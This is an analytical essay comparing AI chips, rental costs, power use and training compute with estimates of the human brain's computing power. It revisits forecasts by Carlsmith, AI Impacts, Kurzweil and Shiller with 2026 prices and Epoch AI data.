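Carlsmith gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match one brain. If he is right, there is at least a 90% chance that this one site has enough computing power to match a brain, given the right software. It has enough for 1.5 million brains at his best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and enough for 15,000 at 10^17, the top of his mechanistic range.

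The 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith derived from Beniaguev's single-neuron networks is slightly more than Colossus 2 can do at 16 bits, but less than the 3 × 10^21 it can do at 8 bits. A full simulation of the brain's chemistry is still far out of reach. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it would take 10^25 FLOP/s, nearly 7,000 times what Colossus 2 can do at 16 bits.

All this assumes that the chips run at their peak and that the network between them doesn't slow them down. On the TEPS measure, which counts messages instead of arithmetic, matching one brain takes between 360 and 13,000 H100s. Even at the higher figure, 1.5 million H100s would be enough for more than a hundred brains, if communication grew in proportion to the number of chips.

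### AI Impacts' calculation

A machine as large as Colossus 2 can exist long before anyone could afford to use one in place of a worker. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated when hardware would match a brain at no more than a human's cost. It used this formula:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

Here C is the computing speed a dollar bought at the time, H is the speed a dollar would have to buy, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. The logarithm gives T, the number of years it takes C to grow to H. A negative T means that C already exceeds H.

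AI Impacts calculated H by dividing its estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, by $2.6 million, the price of a computer that costs $100 an hour over three years. This gave 4 × 10^9 to 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar. It based the brain figures on its TEPS estimate, which it used as a rough proxy for arithmetic. They are 10 to 340 times Carlsmith's later best guess.

In 2017, cheap hardware provided between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Performance per dollar had recently been growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years (16% a year at the slower rate), compared with tenfold every four years (78% a year) over the longer run.

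Hardware had reached the threshold 14 years earlier under the most favourable figures for the brain and for prices, but was still 41 years away under the least favourable. Both estimates use the slow growth rate, since it gives a longer gap in either direction. With growth of 78% a year, the 41 years would shrink to between 10 and 11.

AI Impacts also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input, which gave a 20% to 40% chance that the crossing had already happened. Its final estimate was a 30% chance that the crossing had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040 and 25% that it would happen later, though AI Impacts said it was not confident in these numbers.

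### The calculation with 2026 prices

The formula works as well with rental prices, which are easier to find than the prices large buyers pay for chips. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that rate, $100 an hour rents 22 H100s, which together perform about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits. This is more than twice the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain and about a fifteenth of the top.

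For R, Epoch finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. AI Impacts' range for the brain then gives:

log_1.49(10^16 ÷ 2.2 × 10^16) ≈ −2 years

log_1.49(3.4 × 10^17 ÷ 2.2 × 10^16) ≈ 7 years

Hardware would therefore reach human cost between 2024 and 2033, even using AI Impacts' rather high figures for the brain. This range is much narrower than the 2017 range mostly because it uses a single price and a single growth rate, not because anyone has become much more certain about the brain.

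The next table applies the same price and growth rate to the estimates from the start of this section. The last column uses the stricter limit of $10 an hour.

| Estimate for the brain | H100s needed | Rent per hour | Years until $100 an hour | Years until $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.01 | 4.5 cents | Already cheaper | Already cheaper |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 0.1 | 45 cents | Already cheaper | Already cheaper |
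| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | $4.50 | Already cheaper | Already cheaper |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 | $45 | Already cheaper | 4 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | $450 | 4 | 9 or 10 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 million | $4.5 million | 27 | 33 |

By Carlsmith's best guess, computing power equal to the brain's costs less than half of a $10 hourly wage. The growth rate of computing power per dollar matters only for the higher estimates. At AI Impacts' slow rate of 16% a year, the price of 10^17 FLOP/s would take 10 years to fall to $100 an hour, and the price of 10^21 FLOP/s would take about 72.

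These prices assume peak speed, so useful arithmetic costs more. But $4.50 is a high rate for an H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites market data that put the rate near $3 in August. Large companies can also lower their costs by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much performance as one spent on H100s and similar chips.

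The formula's weakest assumption at the moment is that computing gets steadily cheaper, because rental prices rose during 2026. According to the Russian article, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour at the start of the year. At that price, hardware to match a brain that needed 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s would have cost about $80 an hour in January, less than the human wage AI Impacts used, and nearly $120 by August.

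Prices rose faster for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, citing data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips on offer changed in that time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes large clusters as hard to rent.

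Epoch's 49% can still be right, because it measures what buyers get per dollar spent on new chips, while rents also depend on demand for existing chips. But the improvement Epoch measured was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a doubling as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A forecast that extends such a short trend a few years ahead could easily be off by a few years.

### Power

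Computers still use much more power than a brain for the same amount of arithmetic, on most estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the computing equipment at Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. That is about 630 watts for each of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which each do about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain also does about 10^15 FLOP/s, and it runs on 20 watts, so the data centre uses about 32 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic.

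| Estimate for the brain | Power at Colossus 2's efficiency | Compared with 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6.3 watts | A third as much |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 63 watts | 3 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 630 watts | 32 times |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 6.3 kilowatts | 320 times |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 63 kilowatts | 3,200 times |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 630 megawatts | 32 million times |

At 8-bit precision, all these figures halve. If the lowest estimate is right, the data centre is already more efficient than a brain.

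Other sites use more power for the same computing capacity. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws about 1,037 megawatts and has less computing capacity than Colossus 2, so it must use at least 690 watts per H100-equivalent.

The Earth Simulator used 3.2 megawatts to do 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would have taken about 90 megawatts. LineShine draws 42 megawatts in total, but at its efficiency 10^15 FLOP/s of the same 64-bit arithmetic would take only about 19 kilowatts. Efficiency therefore improved more than 4,000-fold in 24 years.

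Electricity is a small part of the price of computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 630 watts costs about 6 cents an hour, little more than 1% of what Nebius charges for an H100. A machine can therefore be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still cost less than a person's wage. The extra power matters more to a company that wants to run millions of such machines.

### How the old forecasts turned out

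Forecasters generally did well at predicting the speed of the best supercomputer, regardless of price. In 1997, Bostrom gave date ranges for when supercomputers would reach 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and both speeds were reached within those ranges. In the late 1970s, Moravec predicted 10^12 operations a second by about 2000, and the ASCI Red supercomputer at Sandia reached that speed in 1997.

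| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974: 10^12 operations per second by about 1984 | ASCI Red, 1997 | 13 years too early, though nobody funded the project he had in mind |
| Moravec, 1976: a million PDP-10s for $1 million by about 1986 | No machine at any price was that fast until the 1990s | More than 10 years too early |
| Moravec, late 1970s: 10^12 operations per second by about 2000 | ASCI Red, 1997 | About right |
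| Moravec, mid-1980s: 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 exceeded this in 2022 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997: 10^14 in the best supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997: 10^17 in the best supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | Summit, 2018 | Right |
| Moravec, 1997: 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | The RTX 4090 does about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 | About right |
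| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005: 1 to 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2020 | The same card falls short by a factor of 200 to 400 | Much too early |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million, 2019 to 2042 | $1 million rents about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for three years | 2019 was too early, but 2042 is still possible |

The RTX 4090 cost about $1,600 at its 2022 launch, not including the rest of the PC. Its speed of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s can't be compared directly with Moravec's estimate, because it applies to the regular arithmetic that graphics cards are good at, while he meant general-purpose instructions. Under Grace's conversion, his 10^14 instructions per second equal about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the card is fast enough by that standard.

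Kurzweil's forecasts failed mainly because he expected computers to double in power about every year. At 49% growth a year, closing the gap of a factor of 200 would take about 13 years, so the $1,000 brain-level computer he predicted would arrive in the mid-2030s. Lower-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap, since the card's quoted speed is for 32-bit numbers.

Grace doubted that $1,000 was the right price to wait for. A $1,000 computer that lasts a few years and works 40 hours a week costs about 16 cents an hour, and a person can earn several hundred times that. She expected someone to build a human-level machine once the hardware cost $1 million, which should happen more than a decade before it costs $1,000.

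Her own forecast, from 2015, was also too optimistic about prices. She put the cost of running 10^16 FLOP/s at $1,000 an hour and expected prices to fall tenfold every four years. That speed should now cost less than $2 an hour, but renting it from Nebius costs $45 an hour. The difference is partly because her figure was for cheap hardware, while Nebius has to cover its other costs and make a profit. She expected Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOP/s to cost $100 an hour by 2027. It now costs about $4,500 an hour, and would reach $100 around 2036 if performance per dollar grows 49% a year.

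### Estimates that put the crossing later

Some people still think hardware hasn't caught up. According to an estimate posted on an online forum in 2026, the best supercomputers will reach the brain's level between 2031 and 2033.

The post gets its figures for the brain in two ways. One starts from published limits of 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 logical operations a second, based on Landauer's principle. The post counts 409 such operations to add two 32-bit numbers, so the brain could do at most 5 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing the lower Landauer limit of 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second by 409 gives less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

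The other way starts from language. It supposes that a person knows 100,000 signs, which is a vocabulary of 20,000 words multiplied by five for the senses, and that each sign gets its meaning from its links to all the others. That makes about 5 × 10^9 links. The calculation squares this number to allow for learning, then multiplies by 2.8 words a second:

(5 × 10^9)^2 × 2.8 ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The two results are similar, but the second depends heavily on the number of signs. Without the multiplication by five, it falls by a factor of 625, to about 10^17. The calculation also doesn't show that a brain, or a computer doing the same work, has to consider every pair of links whenever it hears a word. The post treats both results as guesses at an upper limit.

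Even if these figures for the brain are right, the forecast gives dates of 2031 to 2033 because it extends the TOP500 trend, which measures 64-bit arithmetic on scientific supercomputers. Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceXAI data centre for AI, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. At 16 bits, that is 10^20 and then 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so it had reached even the higher Landauer figure before the forecast appeared.

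The same forecast puts human-level AI on ordinary commercial hardware at about 2077, on the assumption that such hardware is 10,000 times slower than the top supercomputers. That date seems too late even on the forecast's own assumptions. Reaching 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s by 2031 would require supercomputers to become about ten times faster every four years. At that pace, commercial hardware would become 10,000 times faster in 16 years, or by about 2047. In the rental calculation, the price of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s similarly falls to $100 an hour around 2046.

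Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make a more careful case about price in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, advised semiconductor companies and was working at OpenAI when they wrote it. They estimate the chance that AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. One condition is that running such a system to do one person's work costs less than $25 an hour. They give this a 16% chance, assuming developers have already found the necessary algorithms.

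One analysis estimates that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. It predicts at most a 100-fold improvement within 15 years, mostly from better chip design, because the energy efficiency of transistors is approaching physical limits and nothing is ready to replace them. Its estimate of how much computing an AI would need is very uncertain, with an 80% chance that the amount is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's figure in either direction.

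Their pessimism about hardware may be too strong. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year until 2043, it would improve about 600-fold. But a system that needed 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would still be too expensive. Renting that much computing power costs $450,000 to $4.5 million an hour today, and would still cost at least $750 an hour in 2043.

The estimate for the brain makes the larger difference. One H100 already provides about 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, for well under $25 an hour. But 10^15 FLOP/s lies outside the central 80% of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's distribution. Landauer's limit counts against the top of their range for the same reason it counts against the single-neuron estimate.

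If their 100-fold improvement started from today's rental prices, renting up to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s would cost less than $25 an hour. Carlsmith's entire mechanistic range falls within that limit, so someone who accepts his figures can share their doubts about future chips and still expect affordable hardware well before 2043.

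## How much computing do AI systems use while running, compared with a brain?

Chip speeds and prices show how much computing power is available, but a running AI system may use only a small part of it for each user, because the same chips usually serve many people at once. A comparison with a brain should therefore count the operations the system performs for one user.

### Two operations per parameter

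A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. For each token, it does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter it uses:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the "active" ones, for any one token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released for download in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral, 2026). According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks called experts, and each step uses only four of them plus one shared expert. This design lets the model store a great deal while using about 5% of its parameters at a time.

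At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the calculation is:

2 × 52 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP × 50 tokens per second ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 190 times less than Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. It is about half the bottom of his mechanistic range, 10^13, and nearly 20,000 times less than the top, 10^17. The model would write about 37 words a second. At a normal speaking pace of 2.8 words a second, it would need only 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

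Storing the model in memory takes far more hardware than doing its calculations. At 16 bits per parameter, its 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes, which requires the memory of 27 H100s, although one H100 could in principle do the calculations for 190 conversations. According to news.at, every example in Mistral's documentation uses eight graphics processors to run the model. Eight Blackwell Ultras have just enough memory for the 16-bit version, and a compressed version is also available.

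Mistral's prices suggest that chips serving such a model do useful arithmetic at well below their peak rate. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so an hour of writing at 50 tokens a second costs about 38 cents. The arithmetic for that hour of writing would cost about 2 cents on an H100 running at full speed, at Nebius's rate of $4.50 an hour. Some of the difference is profit and other costs, but some is probably time the chips spend waiting for data.

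### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones to work out which matter. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

GPT-3 shows how much this can add. It has 96 layers and represents each token in each layer as 12,288 numbers. Comparing the current token with an earlier one takes a multiplication and an addition for each of those numbers, and blending in the earlier token's information takes another of each. If every layer looked at every earlier token, the total would be:

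4 × 12,288 × 96 ≈ 4.7 million FLOP per earlier token

GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens at once, so attention added at most 10 billion FLOP per token to the 350 billion that its parameters required, or about 3%. With a million earlier tokens, attention would take 4.7 trillion FLOP per token, 13 times as much as the parameters. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-3 with this longer context would need 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a quarter of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

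Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. Designers have found ways to reduce the computation that attention requires, such as limiting some layers to nearby text, so GPT-3's figures don't apply directly. Even so, 10^11 FLOP per token is best treated as an estimate for short texts.

The model also processes the text it receives, using about two operations per active parameter for each token. Someone who submits a long report and asks for a one-paragraph summary pays mostly for input. Mistral charges a third as much for input as for output, probably because a chip can process many input tokens each time it fetches a parameter, but must produce the output tokens of a conversation one after another. Input that the system has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the usual input price.

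### Why a parameter is not a synapse

A brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Mistral Large 4 has parameters. This ratio is a poor guide to ability, though people often compare the two numbers because parameters and synapses both set how strongly one unit affects another, and both change with learning.

Parameters do their work much more often. At 50 tokens a second, the model uses each of its 52 billion active parameters 50 times a second, while an average synapse receives a spike once a second at most. Counting uses instead of parts gives:

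52 billion parameters × 50 uses per second ≈ 2.6 × 10^12 uses per second

The brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second, so by this count the brain does 4 to 400 times as much computing as the AI system. It has 2,000 to 20,000 times as many synapses as the system has active parameters.

A model can also apply the same parameters at every position in a text, while the brain may need separate synapses for each position, as in Byrnes's example of edge detection.

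In other ways a synapse does more than a parameter. Its effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over time. Its strength can also change while a person is thinking, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while the model runs. The model keeps track of a conversation by storing intermediate results for each token, which take up memory that the parameter count doesn't include.

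Even the amount of information in a parameter and a synapse is hard to compare. A 16-bit parameter takes up more than three times the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found a synapse could hold. But developers can often compress parameters to 8 or 4 bits with little loss, and the brain may store the same information in many synapses. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, so a model could match a person's capabilities with 10^12 parameters or fall short with 10^14.

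### Spending more on one task

The 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s above is for one copy of the model writing one answer. Users and developers can use far more computing on a single task in three main ways.

One way to use more computation on an answer is to let the model reason for longer. Developers train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often hide most of these steps from the user. A reply of a few hundred tokens may follow tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. This increases the total computation but not the rate, because the model writes no faster.

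Another way to use more computing while a model runs is to make many attempts at the same problem in parallel and choose the best or most common answer. This works particularly well when a program can check the answers, for example by running tests on computer code. Developers can also set up agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a web browser. A group of agents can divide up a job and check one another's work.

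The table applies Mistral Large 4's figures to four imaginary tasks. It counts only the tokens the model writes and leaves out attention.

| Task | Tokens written | Computation | Time for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Price of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 300 | 3 × 10^13 FLOP | 0.03 seconds | Under a tenth of a cent |
| Answer after long reasoning | 30,000 | 3 × 10^15 FLOP | 3 seconds | 6 cents |
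| 100 parallel attempts with long reasoning | 3 million | 3 × 10^17 FLOP | 5 minutes | $6.30 |
| 100 agents writing for eight hours | 144 million | 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP | 4 hours | About $300 |

The hundred agents use 500,000 times as much computation as the short answer, but by Carlsmith's best guess that is only about half of what one brain would do in the same eight hours. Matching the brain would take two agents if it does 10^13 FLOP/s and nearly 20,000 if it does 10^17.

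Real agents would use more than this, because they also read files, web pages and each other's messages. They often reread the same material at every step, so the low price of stored input matters to people who run them.

Agents already affect how much computing power AI companies buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes very rapid growth in demand for the best language models during 2026, particularly for coding and tasks that agents do. Anthropic, a major seller of coding agents, was reportedly set to increase its spending on computing from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. These figures don't measure the computation used for a typical task, because they include research spending and part of the increase reflects higher prices.

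### How many brains the world's AI chips would equal

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 16 bits, their combined peak speed is:

20 million × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Not all of these chips were running, because data-centre operators need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in use, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered and doesn't subtract retired chips, though Epoch expects these to be few.

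The leading AI developers use at most about half of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them had in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The next table converts these estimates into brain equivalents.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^17 FLOP/s |
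|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 2 billion | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Chips probably running | 12 to 16 million | 1.2 to 1.6 billion | 12 to 16 million | 120,000 to 160,000 |
| The five developers together | 6.1 million | 610 million | 6.1 million | 61,000 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 174 million | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 158 million | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
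| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 119 million | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 62 million | 615,000 | 6,000 |

Even if a brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equal only a quarter of the world's roughly 8 billion brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, they equal about 20 million brains, and at 10^17, about 200,000. Using the chips' 8-bit speeds would double every figure.

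These numbers are already out of date. Colossus 2 alone had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, nearly as many as OpenAI used in total eleven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would match 8 billion brains in the spring of 2027 if each brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, in 2031 if each performs 10^15, and in 2035 if each performs 10^17. The later dates are doubtful because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks that such growth could last only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

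Estimates for individual developers are less certain than the world total. OpenAI has reported that the power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips by assuming which chips OpenAI used, and got a broadly similar figure from reports of the company's spending. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google owns far more, but it rents much of its capacity to other companies and uses some for its own services.

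Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Much of the remaining capacity runs programs that nobody would compare with a person. Meta, for example, has used roughly half of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

OpenAI's own use shows how thinly even a leading developer's hardware is spread. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went on research and training, and the other half served around a billion users. Taking the capacity at the end of the year, each user's share was:

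870,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 1 billion users ≈ 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for one brain. With that much computing power, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could write about eight tokens a second continuously. Most people use a chatbot for only a small part of the day, so the system can give them much more computing power during that time. The calculation leaves out copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says a developer's total could change by 10% to 25% depending on how such copies are counted.

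### Shiller's estimate of person-like systems

Future AI systems may not need as much computing power as a brain to behave like a person. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how many person-like systems the world's chips could run. He counts a system as a "digital mind" if it has enough of certain visible traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. He leaves open whether such systems would be conscious.

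His calculation has three steps. He projects the world's total computing power, assumes that some fraction of it will run digital minds, and divides the result by the amount that one of them needs:

Number of minds = total FLOP/s × share used for digital minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

For the first step, Shiller starts from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s of new chips in 2025. This agrees well with Epoch's figures, in which the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents that year, an increase of about 13 million. His five scenarios for 2030 range from 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, if chips stop improving and production stays constant, to 10^24. The moderate scenario gives 6 × 10^23, about 30 times the stock at the end of 2025. If Epoch is right about growth in 2026, the stock would have to grow by about 80% a year after that to reach this level.

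He considers shares between 0.001% and 10%, with 0.001% to 0.1% the most plausible, and admits that the limits aren't particularly principled. He uses several figures for the computing power per mind, including Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Llama-2 7B, a small Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, needs at 100 tokens a second.

The table gives his results for 2030 in the moderate scenario. The row for Mistral Large 4 applies his method to a newer model.

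| Yardstick for one mind | FLOP/s | Minds with 0.01% of the chips | Minds with 0.1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 | 62,000 | 620,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens a second | 10^13 | 5.9 million | 59 million |
| Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 44 million | 440 million |

For 2050, the same two shares and Shiller's two yardsticks give estimates from 3 million to more than 20 billion digital minds. Using a small language model instead of a brain as the yardstick multiplies the estimate by about 700, while his most optimistic chip forecast for 2030 is only 14 times his most pessimistic. The number of digital minds that chips could support therefore depends much more on how much computation a person-like system needs than on how many chips companies make in the next few years.

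Some of the report's other comparison figures need correcting. Shiller says Llama-3 405B, a much larger model, uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, but his own rule of two operations per parameter gives 8 × 10^13. He also gives two figures for a mouse's brain, 10^12 in the text and 7 × 10^13 in a table. The lower figure matches his method, which divides Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain by 1,000 because a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person.

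Shiller separately estimated demand by guessing how many people would adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, tutors and employees. His median estimate is about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. He concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number.

That conclusion is reasonable if a small model is enough. If each mind needed as much computing power as a brain, 0.01% of the chips could run only 62,000 minds in 2030, far fewer than the 5 million that people would want. These figures overstate the shortfall because most digital minds would be idle much of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so the hardware for one could serve up to 28 if their users spread their conversations evenly through the week. He also expects companies to buy more chips, or use more of those they have, if demand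 is high. But with brain-level computing power for each mind, meeting his demand estimate for 2050 would take much more than the 0.1% of chips that he considers plausible.

### Why a brain's worth of chips is not a worker

Even if suitable software existed, "20 million brains" would not be equivalent to 20 million extra workers, because the figure would be too high in some ways and too low in others.

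Some corrections raise this number. Chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so 20 million brain-equivalents running constantly would provide as many hours as 84 million employees. A job also doesn't use everything a brain does. Shiller points out that much of the brain handles the body, the senses and movement, and that people born with only one half of the cortex can live normally. He suggests 10^14 FLOP/s for the parts that matter for thinking, which would raise the number another tenfold.

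Other corrections lower the estimate of 20 million. It assumes that every chip runs at its peak, and it includes chips that companies use for research, need for other products or haven't installed.

The larger problem is that AI systems don't divide into individual workers. On arithmetic alone, the same chips could run Mistral Large 4 to produce nearly 4 billion streams of text at once, each at 50 tokens a second. Those streams would come from copies of one model with the same knowledge and weaknesses, so a billion of them might add little to what a thousand could do on a hard problem. Shiller notes that one model on one group of chips could also act as a hundred different virtual friends, which makes it unclear how many individuals to count. He thinks companies may choose specialised tools with a few AI overseers rather than full replacements for human employees.

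Employees also get better at a job by doing it, and employers hire them partly for what they will learn. A language model with fixed parameters can keep notes and look things up, but it gets most of its abilities from training, before it starts work.

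## How does training an AI compare with a human lifetime of learning?

To compare an AI's training with a person's upbringing, one can multiply the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to mature. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so Carlsmith's best guess for the brain gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

AI developers' largest training runs passed this total around 2022, and by 2025 the largest had exceeded it several hundred times over.

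### A lifetime in FLOP

The number of years counted makes little difference to the result. Counting 18 years instead of 30 lowers it by 40%, while a tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes it tenfold.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, against two for running it. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens:

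6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a third of a lifetime. By the same rule, Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October 2021, took nearly 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, was one of the first models clearly above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts PaLM's training at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training Grok 4 (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10^26. Both figures are outside estimates because neither company has published its own. The table converts them into human lifetimes.

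| Estimate for the brain | One lifetime | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Well-known training run of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 FLOP | 200 | 5,000 | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 500 | PaLM, 2022 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 50 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | a fifth | 5 | Grok 4, 2025 |
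| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 | None |

There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4,000 human lifetimes. Colossus 2 could do that in about twelve weeks at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, so a run of that size is at least possible.

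Some people think these multiples are too high because the brain does much more computation to learn than to act. One researcher allows about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, on the grounds that the changes inside a synapse follow complicated dynamics over hundredths of a second. Slow processes in the cell can't affect a split-second decision, but they could still affect what a person learns. Over 3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years, his figure gives:

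10^14 synapses × 1,000 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^8 seconds = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is slightly more computation than GPT-4's training used. Assuming one FLOP instead of 1,000 lowers the estimate to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-4's training used more than 600 times that. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

A lifetime's worth of computation is now fairly cheap. A 2025 estimate on an online forum put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which its author took as roughly a human lifetime, at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 five years later. So far the price has risen instead. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 83,000 hours to do this much computation, which costs $375,000 at Nebius's rate of $4.50 an hour. Training runs often reach only about 40% of the peak, which would raise the cost to more than $900,000. On the same assumptions,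 10^24 FLOP costs about $3 million.

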